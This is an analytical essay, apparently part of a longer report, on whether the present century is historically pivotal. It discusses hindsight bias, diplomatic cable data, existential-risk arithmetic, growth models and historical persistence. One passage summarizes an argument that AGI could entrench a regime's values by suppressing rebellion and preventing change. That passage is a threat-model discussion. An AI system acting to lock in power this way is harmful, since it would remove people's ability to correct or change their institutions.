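The American philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that nobody can fully know the significance of an event when it happens, because significance depends partly on what happens later. To show that even perfect knowledge of the present would not be enough, he imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows about and records every event as it occurs. As Northcott (2026) explains in *What did Danto show?*, the Chronicler could record the revolt in Prague that set off a war in 1618, but could not write that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody knew how long the war would last. The chronicle would list Isaac Newton's birth as just another birth.

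Haddock, in *Danto's Dialectic*, finds a gap in this argument. To know an event's significance, a person must know what comes after it, but it doesn't follow that they must live after it. Someone who could predict the later events could know the significance in advance.

Northcott doubts that the problem is special to history. When an animal population splits in two, biologists can't yet tell whether the split will produce a new species. People may also lack the necessary concepts. Some old astronomical photographs contain images of black holes that the first astronomers to see them had no way of recognizing. Northcott thinks this has little practical importance, since everyone already knows that some explanations have to wait.

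Danto's argument rules out certainty about the importance of the present, but MacAskill defines influence in terms of expected good, which requires only probabilities. A gambler can know that a bet is good before knowing whether it will win. The argument also has little force against claims about extinction, because if everyone died this century, no later event could make that less decisive. It has more force against claims about lock-in, because people who believed they had fixed their values forever could be proved wrong later.

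### What seemed important in the 1970s

In *Predicting history*, Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) tested how well people judge the significance of events in their own time, using 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its embassies exchanged between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, official historians chose 1,723 of these cables, or 0.09%, for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, a series required by law to give a thorough and reliable account of American foreign policy. Risi and colleagues treated each cable as an event, and its inclusion in the series as a sign that historians considered it important.

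The diplomats had not rated the importance of their cables, so the researchers worked it out from 22 labels. These included how secret or urgent a cable was and whether it needed the attention of the president or the secretary of state. Historians on the project decided how much each label counted toward a cable's score.

The researchers also built a machine-learning model as a stand-in for Danto's Chronicler. They trained it on the historians' choices for 1973 to 1978, using the text of the cables as well as their labels. The table compares the model's selections for 1979 with those of the simple score. The 1979 test included 321,654 cables, of which the historians had chosen 168.

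| | Score from diplomats' labels | Machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Cables picked as historic | 770 | 200 |
| Picks that historians had chosen | 17 (2.2%) | 27 (13.5%) |
| Chosen cables missed | 151 | 141 |
| Bayes factor of a pick | 43 | 299 |

The Bayes factors are calculated from the other figures. Before anyone looked at its labels, a cable's odds of being among those chosen were 168 to 321,486, or about 1 to 1,914. For a cable picked by its score, the odds were 17 to 753, or about 1 to 44. The Bayes factor is the ratio of these two odds, about 43.

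The diplomats did better than these results first suggest. *Automating History's First Draft* (Scientific American, 2019) describes their score as only weakly related to the historians' choices, since the highest-scoring cables were just four percentage points more likely to be chosen than the lowest-scoring ones. But the average cable had only a 0.09% chance of being chosen, and four percentage points is about 45 times that. The labels contained plenty of information, but important cables were so rare that most picks were still wrong.

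Risi and colleagues showed the effect of rarity by changing the mix of cables. They used the F1 score, which is 1 if a method picks every important cable and no others. The diplomats' labels scored 0.86 when the chosen cables were mixed with an equal number of others, but only 0.05 when all the cables were included.

The same is true of claims about centuries. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 43 would raise the probability of a claim from 50% to 98%. If the claim started at 1 in 10 million, as it does when every century of the next billion years has an equal chance of being the most influential, the same evidence would raise it only to about 1 in 230,000. Nobody knows whether 43 is close to the right figure for judgements about centuries, but when something is that rare, even a good judge's claims to have found it will mostly be wrong.

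Some of the errors may come from how the researchers counted. Of the model's 173 false alarms, 83 were about the same subjects as cables it had picked correctly, and the historians may have printed only one of several cables about the same negotiations. Of the ten cables that scored highest based on the diplomats' labels, eight concerned the most important events of the period, such as the Iranian Revolution. Diplomats may therefore have been better at recognizing important subjects than the table suggests.

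People at the time could not have foreseen every change in what historians would care about. One of the chosen cables was part of a review of a State Department policy against hiring gay people. It was unclassified and administrative, and the model gave it the second-lowest score of any chosen cable. Scholars now see it as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights.

### From cables to centuries

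Matthew Connelly, a historian who worked on the study, told Scientific American that he thinks there is "a kind of narcissism of the present". The cables are weak evidence for this. The prediction that 770 of the 1979 cables would become historic came from the cut-off the researchers chose to get the best F1 score, not from the diplomats, and a higher cut-off would have produced fewer false alarms. Urgency and secrecy are also different from importance, since a sensitive conversation with a foreign leader may need protection even if nothing comes of it.

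The historians' choices are also an imperfect standard. They reflect the judgement of a few people, a few decades later, about what belongs in a history of American diplomacy. They do not measure a cable's effect on the world, and historians in 500 years might choose differently.

The study also compared cables only with other cables from the same seven years. Someone in 1942 could have been right that the decade would matter without knowing which battles historians would later consider important, because mistakes about individual events can cancel out. They don't cancel out if everyone overrates their own time. A study of a single period can't detect this shared error, because the error raises the apparent importance of every event in that period. To detect it, researchers would need comparisons that people in many periods made between their own time and others.

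*Event Flow* (Wevers, Kostkan and Nielbo, 2021) measured how much about 60 events changed the topics on the front pages of ten Dutch newspapers between 1950 and 1995. Some well-known events, including the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*, produced no clear change. The researchers also say that some events that did affect the news are no longer remembered for it, but they did not measure public memory; they chose the events from historical knowledge and Wikipedia. Their list dates the fall of Saigon to July 1969, four days after the moon landing, although it happened in April 1975. If the analysis used that date, the result for Saigon is based on the wrong front pages.

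Surveys provide more direct evidence of salience. In *Representing the collective past*, researchers asked 1,577 people in Turkey to name the six most important public events since their birth. Most of the events they named were recent. People may overrate recent events, or Turkey may have just been through an unusually eventful time. The survey alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and lists of inventions have the same problem.

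### Better records or faster discovery

Karnofsky cites Asimov's chronology, which devotes 553 of its 654 pages to the years after 1500. He also cites a dataset that ranks historical figures by how much space reference works give them. The dataset starts in 800 BC and has more than ten times as many entries for science after 1500 as before. Because the earlier period is much longer, that is at least 46 times as many entries per year.

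Despite the possible bias toward the recent past, Karnofsky thinks the overall picture is right. He suggests that readers look through the books, and points out that economic growth shows a similar pattern with a delay, which makes sense if growth follows science. But readers can't tell from the books which discoveries were left out. The growth figures support an acceleration after about 1800, three centuries later than the change in Asimov's book.

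The year 1500 is an awkward dividing line because printing had spread through Europe in the decades before. Printing helped people build on each other's discoveries and made the records of those discoveries much more likely to survive. Both effects would increase the number of pages about the years after 1500.

Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the forgetting of older events can't explain much of the acceleration in his own list of milestones, though he had earlier accepted that it might produce the whole pattern. He now thinks the greatest milestones are likely to be remembered. He adds that his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, which are too recent for people to have forgotten anything so important. He also thinks people recognized most milestones immediately, including the internet and AI.

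That is plausible for printing, but the cable study gives reason to doubt that people usually recognize important events immediately. Modis also added milestones to his data because most of his older lists stopped before the twentieth century. One new list of 25 milestones came from ChatGPT, and he checked and edited it himself. He emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates, but the few scientists he credits each saw his existing list and suggested only one or two additions. Filling the twentieth-century gap may have been reasonable, but it made the recent record denser without showing that the earlier record was complete.

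To separate faster discovery from better records, researchers could start with something whose true rate they know, such as American presidents, who have taken office at a fairly steady rate. Henry Roediger and Andrew DeSoto, psychologists at Washington University in St. Louis, asked 415 students in 1974, 1991 and 2009, and 497 adults in 2014, to name as many presidents as they could. They found a similar pattern of forgetting each time, according to Scientific American's *When Will Obama Be Forgotten?*. People remembered recent presidents best, along with the first few and those connected with great events such as the end of slavery, History News Network reports. In a history written from memory, presidents would therefore seem to take office more often toward the present, but they would also cluster at the beginning and around the Civil War.

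Presidents show how people forget names, not how records of inventions disappear. For that, eclipses might be more useful, because astronomers can calculate when they happened and compare the dates with the surviving records. If inventions and eclipses were equally likely to survive in the records, then

true number of inventions = recorded number ÷ share of eclipses recorded

Suppose a reference work lists 10 inventions from one century and 60 from a later one, and that chroniclers recorded 20% of the visible eclipses in the earlier century and 80% in the later one. Dividing each count by the share of eclipses recorded gives 50 and 75, so a sixfold increase shrinks to one of 50%. This method would misestimate the number of early inventions if chroniclers cared more about eclipses than about ploughs. Another check is to compare successive editions of the same encyclopedia. If the space given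 to the 1820s kept shrinking, even relative to the 1720s, editors would be forgetting or merging events as they became more distant.

### Earlier announcements of a decisive age

MacAskill says that people don't have a good track record of predicting which events will be historically important, and have sometimes been badly wrong. He doesn't provide a record of these predictions, and a few well-documented cases show why one would be hard to compile.

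In *Novum Organum* (1620), the English philosopher Francis Bacon wrote that printing, gunpowder and the compass had changed the world more than any empire or religious sect. He also believed that divine providence intended the great voyages of discovery and the advancement of science to happen in the same age. Bacon judged printing with more than a century of hindsight, but he was predicting the advancement of science, and the Scientific Revolution proved him largely right.

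William Miller, an American preacher, expected Christ to return by March 1844. When that didn't happen, many of his followers settled on 22 October of the same year, but that date also passed without his return. They were making about as strong a claim as anyone can about the importance of their own time.

In its first issue of 2010, the journal *Nature* made a more modest forecast, predicting a dazzling decade of progress. As Spinney (2019) recalls in *History as a giant data set*, by 2020 search engines were supposed to read people's brain signals, and humanity to be well on its way to giving up fossil fuels. In 2020, fossil fuels still supplied about four-fifths of the world's energy. But this was a forecast of fast progress, which could have happened without making the 2010s especially influential.

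People have also underestimated the importance of their own time. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson said that scientists had probably established most of the great underlying principles of physics. Within about a decade, Max Planck had introduced the quantum and Albert Einstein had published special relativity.

Anyone can make a long list of failed prophecies like Miller's, partly because they make good stories. Successful claims are less memorable, because once everyone agrees that an event was important, it no longer seems impressive that somebody said so at the time. Claims about extinction are an extreme case, since if one had come true, nobody would be here to list it. Every such claim on record has therefore either failed or not yet been settled.

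How much to trust a new claim depends, as in MacAskill's calculation about false alarms, on how much more often people make such claims in decisive times than in ordinary ones. If somebody made one in every century, the claims would be worthless as evidence. Even a complete list of failed claims would not be enough to judge this, because it would leave out both the decisive times and the ordinary times when nobody made a claim.

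The reasons behind a claim also matter. Miller calculated his date from biblical prophecies, while von Foerster extended a curve of population growth. Their failures are weak evidence about whether an estimate of the risk from engineered viruses is accurate. A useful track record would include only claims based on similar kinds of evidence, which would leave few cases to count.

### Calculations that do not depend on impressions

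Salience and confirmation bias are good reasons to distrust the feeling that the present is decisive, and they support MacAskill's suspicion that concluding this is a sign of bad reasoning. They weaken the argument about physical limits much less. A historian in the year 5000 who repeated Karnofsky's calculation about atoms would get the same answer, even if the twenty-first century seemed unremarkable by then.

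Measured growth rates are also fairly safe from bias, though it could still affect which measurements people emphasize and whether they expect growth to slow down or explode.

The biases most weaken the inference from fast growth to great influence, where people have no comparable measurements and must rely on their own judgement.

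## Whether choices made now can last if change is slow

People can shape the distant future only if the effects of their actions last that long. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill discusses the common objection that these effects "wash out" over long enough periods. People who make this objection often treat extinction as an exception because it is permanent. Lock-in, if possible, would be another exception. Neither requires explosive economic growth by definition, so people who expect slow growth still have to ask whether events this century could determine either outcome.

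### Survival at a constant risk

Extinction is permanent, but averting it this century does not protect humanity from later catastrophes. The value of averting it therefore depends on how long humanity survives afterward.

Ord's 2020 estimate gave humanity a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of most of its potential, over the following century. In a 2024 talk, he said that the danger from climate change had fallen since then and that the danger from nuclear war had risen. If the risk stayed at one in six in every century, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be

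(5/6)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 16%

The chance of surviving 82 centuries, about as long as growth of 2% a year could last, would be about 1 in 3 million. Adding together the chances of surviving one century, two centuries and so on gives the expected length of the future:

5/6 + (5/6)<sup>2</sup> + (5/6)<sup>3</sup> + … = 5 centuries

The Earth may stay habitable for another ten million centuries, but at this level of risk humanity could expect to survive only five.

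The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, uses this arithmetic against people who believe both that the risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. If each century is worth *v* and the risk per century is always *r*, the expected value of the future is

*v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

If the risk stays at 20% per century, the expected value of the future is four centuries' worth, compared with nearly a thousand at 0.1%. People who estimate a higher risk should therefore expect the future they are trying to save to be worth less.

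Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*. Their chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*, and surviving it is worth *v* ÷ *r*, counting this century and the expected ones after it. The gain is

*fr* × *v* ÷ *r* = *fv*

If the risk is the same in every century, removing all of this century's risk would be worth one extra century, whether that risk was one in six or one in 600. People in every later century would have the same opportunity, with the same amount at stake, so a constant risk, however high, doesn't make any century special.

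Thorstad also considers futures in which later centuries are worth more. If a century's value grows with the square of its number, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 present centuries, while cutting a 0.2% risk by a tenth is worth about 50,000. So even in these futures, reducing a risk is worth far less when the risk is high.

Exponential growth in value could overturn this result, even at the low rates of a simmer scenario. If value grew by 0.2% a year, each century would be worth 22% more than the one before, while humanity's chance of reaching it would be 17% lower. The gain slightly outweighs the loss, so 250 such centuries would have an expected value of about 4,500 centuries like the present one. But half of that value would come from the last 40 centuries, and humanity's chance of reaching them would be less than one in 10<sup>16</sup>. Value would also have to grow as fast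 as output, which is more plausible if the population grows than if the same number of people get richer.

### A temporary danger

People who think the risk is high can avoid Thorstad's conclusion by arguing that the risk will soon fall, as in Sagan's time of perils. Sagan thought civilizations on many worlds might face such a period and that some would not survive it.

Thorstad accepts that work to help humanity survive a danger of this kind could have astronomical value, but only if the danger is short-lived and the risk afterwards is very low. He calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk starts at 20%. The table repeats the calculation with Ord's estimate of one in six and gives the benefit as a multiple of the present century's value.

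| Risk per century after the danger ends | 2 centuries of danger | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 14 | 8 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 139 | 80 | 32 | 5 | 0.1 |

If the danger lasts 50 centuries, how safe the world would be afterwards hardly matters, because humanity probably wouldn't survive that long. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. They should try hard to stay alive if the danger will last a weekend, but try to enjoy the time they have if it will last a year.

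Even a short time of perils doesn't make the present century more important than the other dangerous centuries, because people have to survive all of them to reach safety. Cutting the risk in any one of them from one in six to 15% raises the chance of surviving that century from 83.3% to 85%, which multiplies the chance of reaching safety by 1.02, whichever century it is. If there were ten dangerous centuries, people who reached the last would have about five times as much at stake as people in the first, since they would no longer have to survive the other nine.

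Supporters can therefore single out this century only if the risk is higher now than in the next few centuries. AI accounts for most of Ord's one-in-six estimate, and without it the risk is roughly one in 15. At that rate per century, humanity would have about a 50% chance of surviving ten centuries. If dangerous AI arrived in one of the later centuries, that century would be the most dangerous.

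Supporters also need to explain why the risk would fall. They usually blame new technology for today's danger, but Thorstad points out that future technology will be more powerful, which by itself suggests that the risk will rise. Sagan and Ord hope that people will become wise enough to control the technology. Ord compares humanity to a young person who has yet to acquire virtues such as patience and unity.

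Thorstad doubts that these virtues would be enough. India and China each have more than 15% of the world's population, so uniting the world would give their governments less than seven times as many people to protect. For a country with 5%, the increase would be twentyfold. He thinks even that falls far short of what supporters need. If the risk fell in proportion, it would go from one in six to one in 120, and the expected future would grow from five centuries to 119. That would be a great improvement, but still far short of the billions of years the argument relies on. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could itself end the danger, which some supporters consider the most likely solution.

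### Slow growth and the length of the danger

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that slow growth could leave people exposed to existing dangers for longer, even if it means they invent new ones more slowly.

Their model uses a hazard rate, written δ, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time. Adding up the hazard rate over all future time gives the cumulative risk, *X*, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is

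e<sup>−*X*</sup>, where *X* = ∫ δ d*t*

Humanity has a chance of avoiding catastrophe only if the hazard rate falls toward zero fast enough to keep *X* finite. Otherwise *X* is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

In the simplest version, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. If growth halves, people spend twice as long at each dangerous level and accumulate twice the risk. If technology stops advancing, the hazard rate stays above zero forever and catastrophe becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. People might be safer at first, but they would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

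This doesn't explain why more advanced technology should ever become safer. For that, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the danger. If *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that people keep, then

consumption = *Ax*

δ = constant × *A*<sup>α</sup> × *x*<sup>β</sup>

Better technology raises the hazard rate, while a lower *x* reduces it. The planner values people's welfare now and, at a discount, in the future. In a poor society, consumption is so valuable that the planner accepts the danger. As people get richer, a little more consumption matters less to them and surviving to enjoy the future matters more, so the planner gives up more consumption for safety. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. An earlier version, Aschenbrenner's *Existential risk and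 growth* (2020), also produced this pattern.

Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Long-run survival is possible in the model only if γ is greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example with γ at 1.5, technology growing by 2% a year and a hazard rate today of 0.1% a year. In this example, the hazard rate peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ahead ten years would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

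They do not calculate the result for a simmer scenario, but their formula sets a limit on it. A survival chance of 65% corresponds to a cumulative risk of 0.43. If technology grew by 0.2% a year from now on, people would spend ten times as long at each level, and the planner would have a less valuable future to protect. The cumulative risk would be at least 4.3, which gives

e<sup>−4.3</sup> ≈ 1.3%

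as the highest possible chance of survival. The peak of the danger would also be at least 250 years away instead of 25. The illustration's numbers are uncertain, so the 1.3% is not a forecast, but in this model slow growth clearly prolongs the time of perils and makes it deadlier.

Growth after people leave the galaxy could be too slow as well. If technology grows in proportion to time to the power *k*, the same parameters allow long-run survival only when *k* is greater than 5. In Patel's scenario, the economy eventually grows with the volume of settled space, so *k* is 3. Catastrophe would then be certain if the model still applied, but the model cannot represent people spreading too far apart for a single disaster to kill them all.

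In the model, a slower economy is dangerous partly because the danger is assumed to come from technology that already exists. Some dangers may come only from developing something new, such as through a risky experiment. If each experiment is equally risky whenever people do it, slowing down spreads the same total risk over more centuries. Stopping before the dangerous experiments would avoid it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of growth on this kind of danger is ambiguous. The difference matters less for the present century's importance, because slow growth spreads both kinds of danger over a longer time, leaving a smaller share in this century.

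Thorstad criticized the earlier model because risk in it came from consumption, while most people who fear extinction worry about AI and engineered diseases, which come from technology. In the 2024 model, technology can raise the hazard rate directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this answers his criticism. But the model still assumes that β is greater than α, so people could reduce the danger by holding their consumption steady and spending all further gains on safety. Thorstad gives an example of how safety spending might fail: people could use technology for deflecting asteroids to send one toward the Earth, which Ord considers a greater risk than the asteroids it would protect against.

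The planner is also far more sensible than any existing government. Each country gains only part of the benefit from making the world safer and would prefer others to pay, so countries will probably spend too little. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that poor policy could weaken or reverse their result. In a December 2025 version, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is usually above zero and may easily be high. That is a reason not to assume slow growth is safe, but it does not show that wealth will make people careful.

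### Ways for values to become fixed

Lock-in could give this century lasting influence even if extinction was never likely. Patel thinks lock-in is implausible in a simmer scenario, because about 50 inventions as important as the computer would arrive over 25,000 years and keep upsetting whatever people had settled on. Vinding says lock-in could also emerge when growth is slow, but does not explain how.

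Patel's argument is strong if each invention has a reasonable chance of overturning a society's values. If that chance were 10%, the values would have only a 0.5% chance of surviving all 50 inventions. They would have at least an even chance of surviving only if each invention had no more than a 1.4% chance of overturning them.

But the same 50 inventions would take 2,500 years at Patel's estimate of today's pace, and the values would have to survive just as many upheavals. Slow growth instead makes lock-in harder because parents would have to pass on the same values ten times as often. At 25 years to a generation, 25,000 years contain 1,000 generations, compared with 100 in 2,500 years.

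Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, consider how a society could escape this problem. They argue that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI able to do essentially all the mental work that people can do, would make it possible for institutions to pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer. Their argument has three steps:

- **Preserving information.** People could store a detailed description of their values digitally, or even store whole minds. Many copies and automatic error correction would keep the record intact.
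- **Executing intentions.** AI systems could apply the record to new situations. They would not age, and other systems could compare them with the originals to check that their goals had not drifted.
- **Preventing disruption.** An institution with enough power could use AI to stop rebellions and defeat outside attacks, and could spread out so that no natural disaster destroyed it.

Earlier regimes have fallen because of foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and technological or social change. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could protect a regime against all of these, but they do not argue that a society protected in this way would be good.

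People can already preserve texts for a long time without AI, but nobody has found a way to make successors apply them as their writers intended. Scribes and printers have kept the text of the Hebrew Bible largely intact for more than 2,000 years. Its readers have disagreed throughout that time about what it requires of them, and no one can ask the original writers to settle the matter.

MacAskill's paper lists a broader range of mechanisms. In an EA Forum post summarizing the paper, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, he says he is not very confident they will occur but thinks they are likely enough to make work on them very valuable. The table sorts them by whether they could work without advanced AI.

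| Mechanism | How it might make choices last | Whether it could work without advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions enforced by AGI | AI systems keep applying the same rules | No |
| Global concentration of power | The winner has no rivals left | Yes, but successors might change course |
| Widespread settlement of space | Early settlers keep territory that later arrivals cannot easily take | Possibly, if people can reach other stars |
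| The first immortal beings | People with fixed views never make way for a new generation | Possibly, through medicine |
| Widespread design of new beings | Designers choose the values with which others begin | Partly, through genetic engineering |
| Lasting self-modification | People make their own values resistant to change | Possibly, through drugs or brain surgery |

Several of these could therefore happen without AGI, which supports Vinding's remark. But all except the concentration of power depend on technology that does not yet exist, and slow growth would delay its arrival. If a reliable way to stop ageing is 50 years away at today's pace, it would be 500 years away at a tenth of that pace. The values that might last forever would then be those of the people alive at that time. A world government could form sooner, but as long as its leaders grew old and died, it would have the weakness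 that ended earlier regimes.

Advanced AI could also produce lock-in without a lasting growth explosion. Patel assumes that AI this powerful would also raise growth, but its owners might not want it to. A government that feared new inventions could use AI to suppress them and keep growth slow for thousands of years. Growth would then be slow because lock-in had already happened. This makes lock-in possible under slow growth, but only by assuming the advanced AI that Patel had left out.

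Vinding also suggests that slow growth may make it easier to influence the future, because people would have more time to gain the knowledge and resources they need. If so, much of the influence would belong to people who had already gained them, which again favours later centuries.

Karnofsky acknowledges that this part of his case needs more work. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, he calls his main discussion of the subject "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no in-depth technical report supports it. Finnveden and colleagues have since made a much fuller argument, but it concerns AGI and gives little support to a version of the claim that relies on slow change.

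### What has lasted for centuries

Historical research offers some evidence about how long choices last without any of these technologies. In many studies, economists have linked conditions in a place today to events there centuries ago.

In a 2010 study, the economist Melissa Dell examined the *mita*, a Spanish colonial system of forced labour in what are now Peru and Bolivia. Between 1573 and 1812, the authorities made more than 200 indigenous communities send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Dell compared districts just inside the boundary of the system with similar ones just outside it. Households inside the boundary now consume about 25% less, and stunted growth is about 6 percentage points more common among their children. If the *mita* caused these differences, its effects have outlasted it by about two centuries.

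Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth reported a longer connection in 2012. German towns where people had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50 were more likely than other towns to have attacks on Jews in the 1920s, and they gave more votes to the Nazi party. This suggests that local hatred survived for nearly 600 years. The link was weaker in towns with more trade or immigration, which fits Patel's view that change wears away what people inherit. It also suggests that prejudice could last longer in a world that changed more slowly.

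The economist Morgan Kelly has questioned whether many such findings are real. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so 250 towns may provide much less evidence than 250 independent cases would. Two unrelated qualities can also seem connected if both change gradually from north to south. *The standard errors of persistence* (Kelly, 2019) tested 27 published studies for this problem. A follow-up, *Understanding Persistence*, added basic controls for geographical trends to 25 studies and found that the effects typically shrank by more than half.

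Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, show how easily unrelated historical and modern data can appear linked. They placed 250 imaginary towns on a map and gave each a "historical" value and a "modern" value. They generated the two sets of values independently, but gave nearby towns similar values within each set. They then measured the link with a *t* statistic, which is the size of an estimated effect divided by its standard error. Researchers usually treat a value above about 2 as statistically significant, and unrelated data should produce one about 5% of the time. Without a correction for the similarity of nearby towns, the *t* statistic exceeded 2 in 38% of the simulations and 4 in 8% of them.

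Conley and Kelly then re-examined a leading result from each of 30 studies in major journals. When they added simple controls for geography, 11 results stopped being significant, even with the original standard errors. With their full method, which also allows for similarities between neighbours, only two remained significant at the 5% level and two more at the 10% level. If none of the 30 effects existed, chance alone would produce about 1.5 significant results at the 5% level and three at the 10% level, close to the two and four they found.

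This does not prove the effects are absent. Conley and Kelly stress that the data may be too weak to measure them, and that history may matter as much as the original researchers believed. They also warn that a problem with one calculation need not affect the others in the same study. A comparison of districts on either side of a boundary, such as Dell's, is partly protected from broad trends because both groups are in the same region, though neighbouring districts can still resemble each other. The literature therefore provides a few plausible cases of effects lasting for centuries, but little reliable evidence about how common such effects are.

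It provides even less evidence about thousands of years. Written history covers about 5,000 years, a fifth of the simmer scenario. Suppose an effect halves every 1,000 years, a slower decline than most economists have tried to measure. About a thousandth of it would remain after 10,000 years, and about one part in 34 million after 25,000 years. Effects that sustain themselves need not fade like this. Farming has lasted for some 12,000 years and spread across the world, but people in several regions began it independently, so no single group of early farmers determined whether the world would have agriculture.

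Lasting effects can also be unintended. The officials who ran the *mita* wanted silver and could not have foreseen its effect on children's height in the twenty-first century. To be influential in MacAskill's sense, people today would need to know which of their choices will last and whether the results will be good.

Extinctions are the clearest examples of human actions with effects lasting more than 10,000 years. Hunters probably helped to wipe out mammoths, giant ground sloths and many other large animals, although scientists still disagree about how much changes in climate contributed. No government, religion or set of laws has lasted nearly that long.
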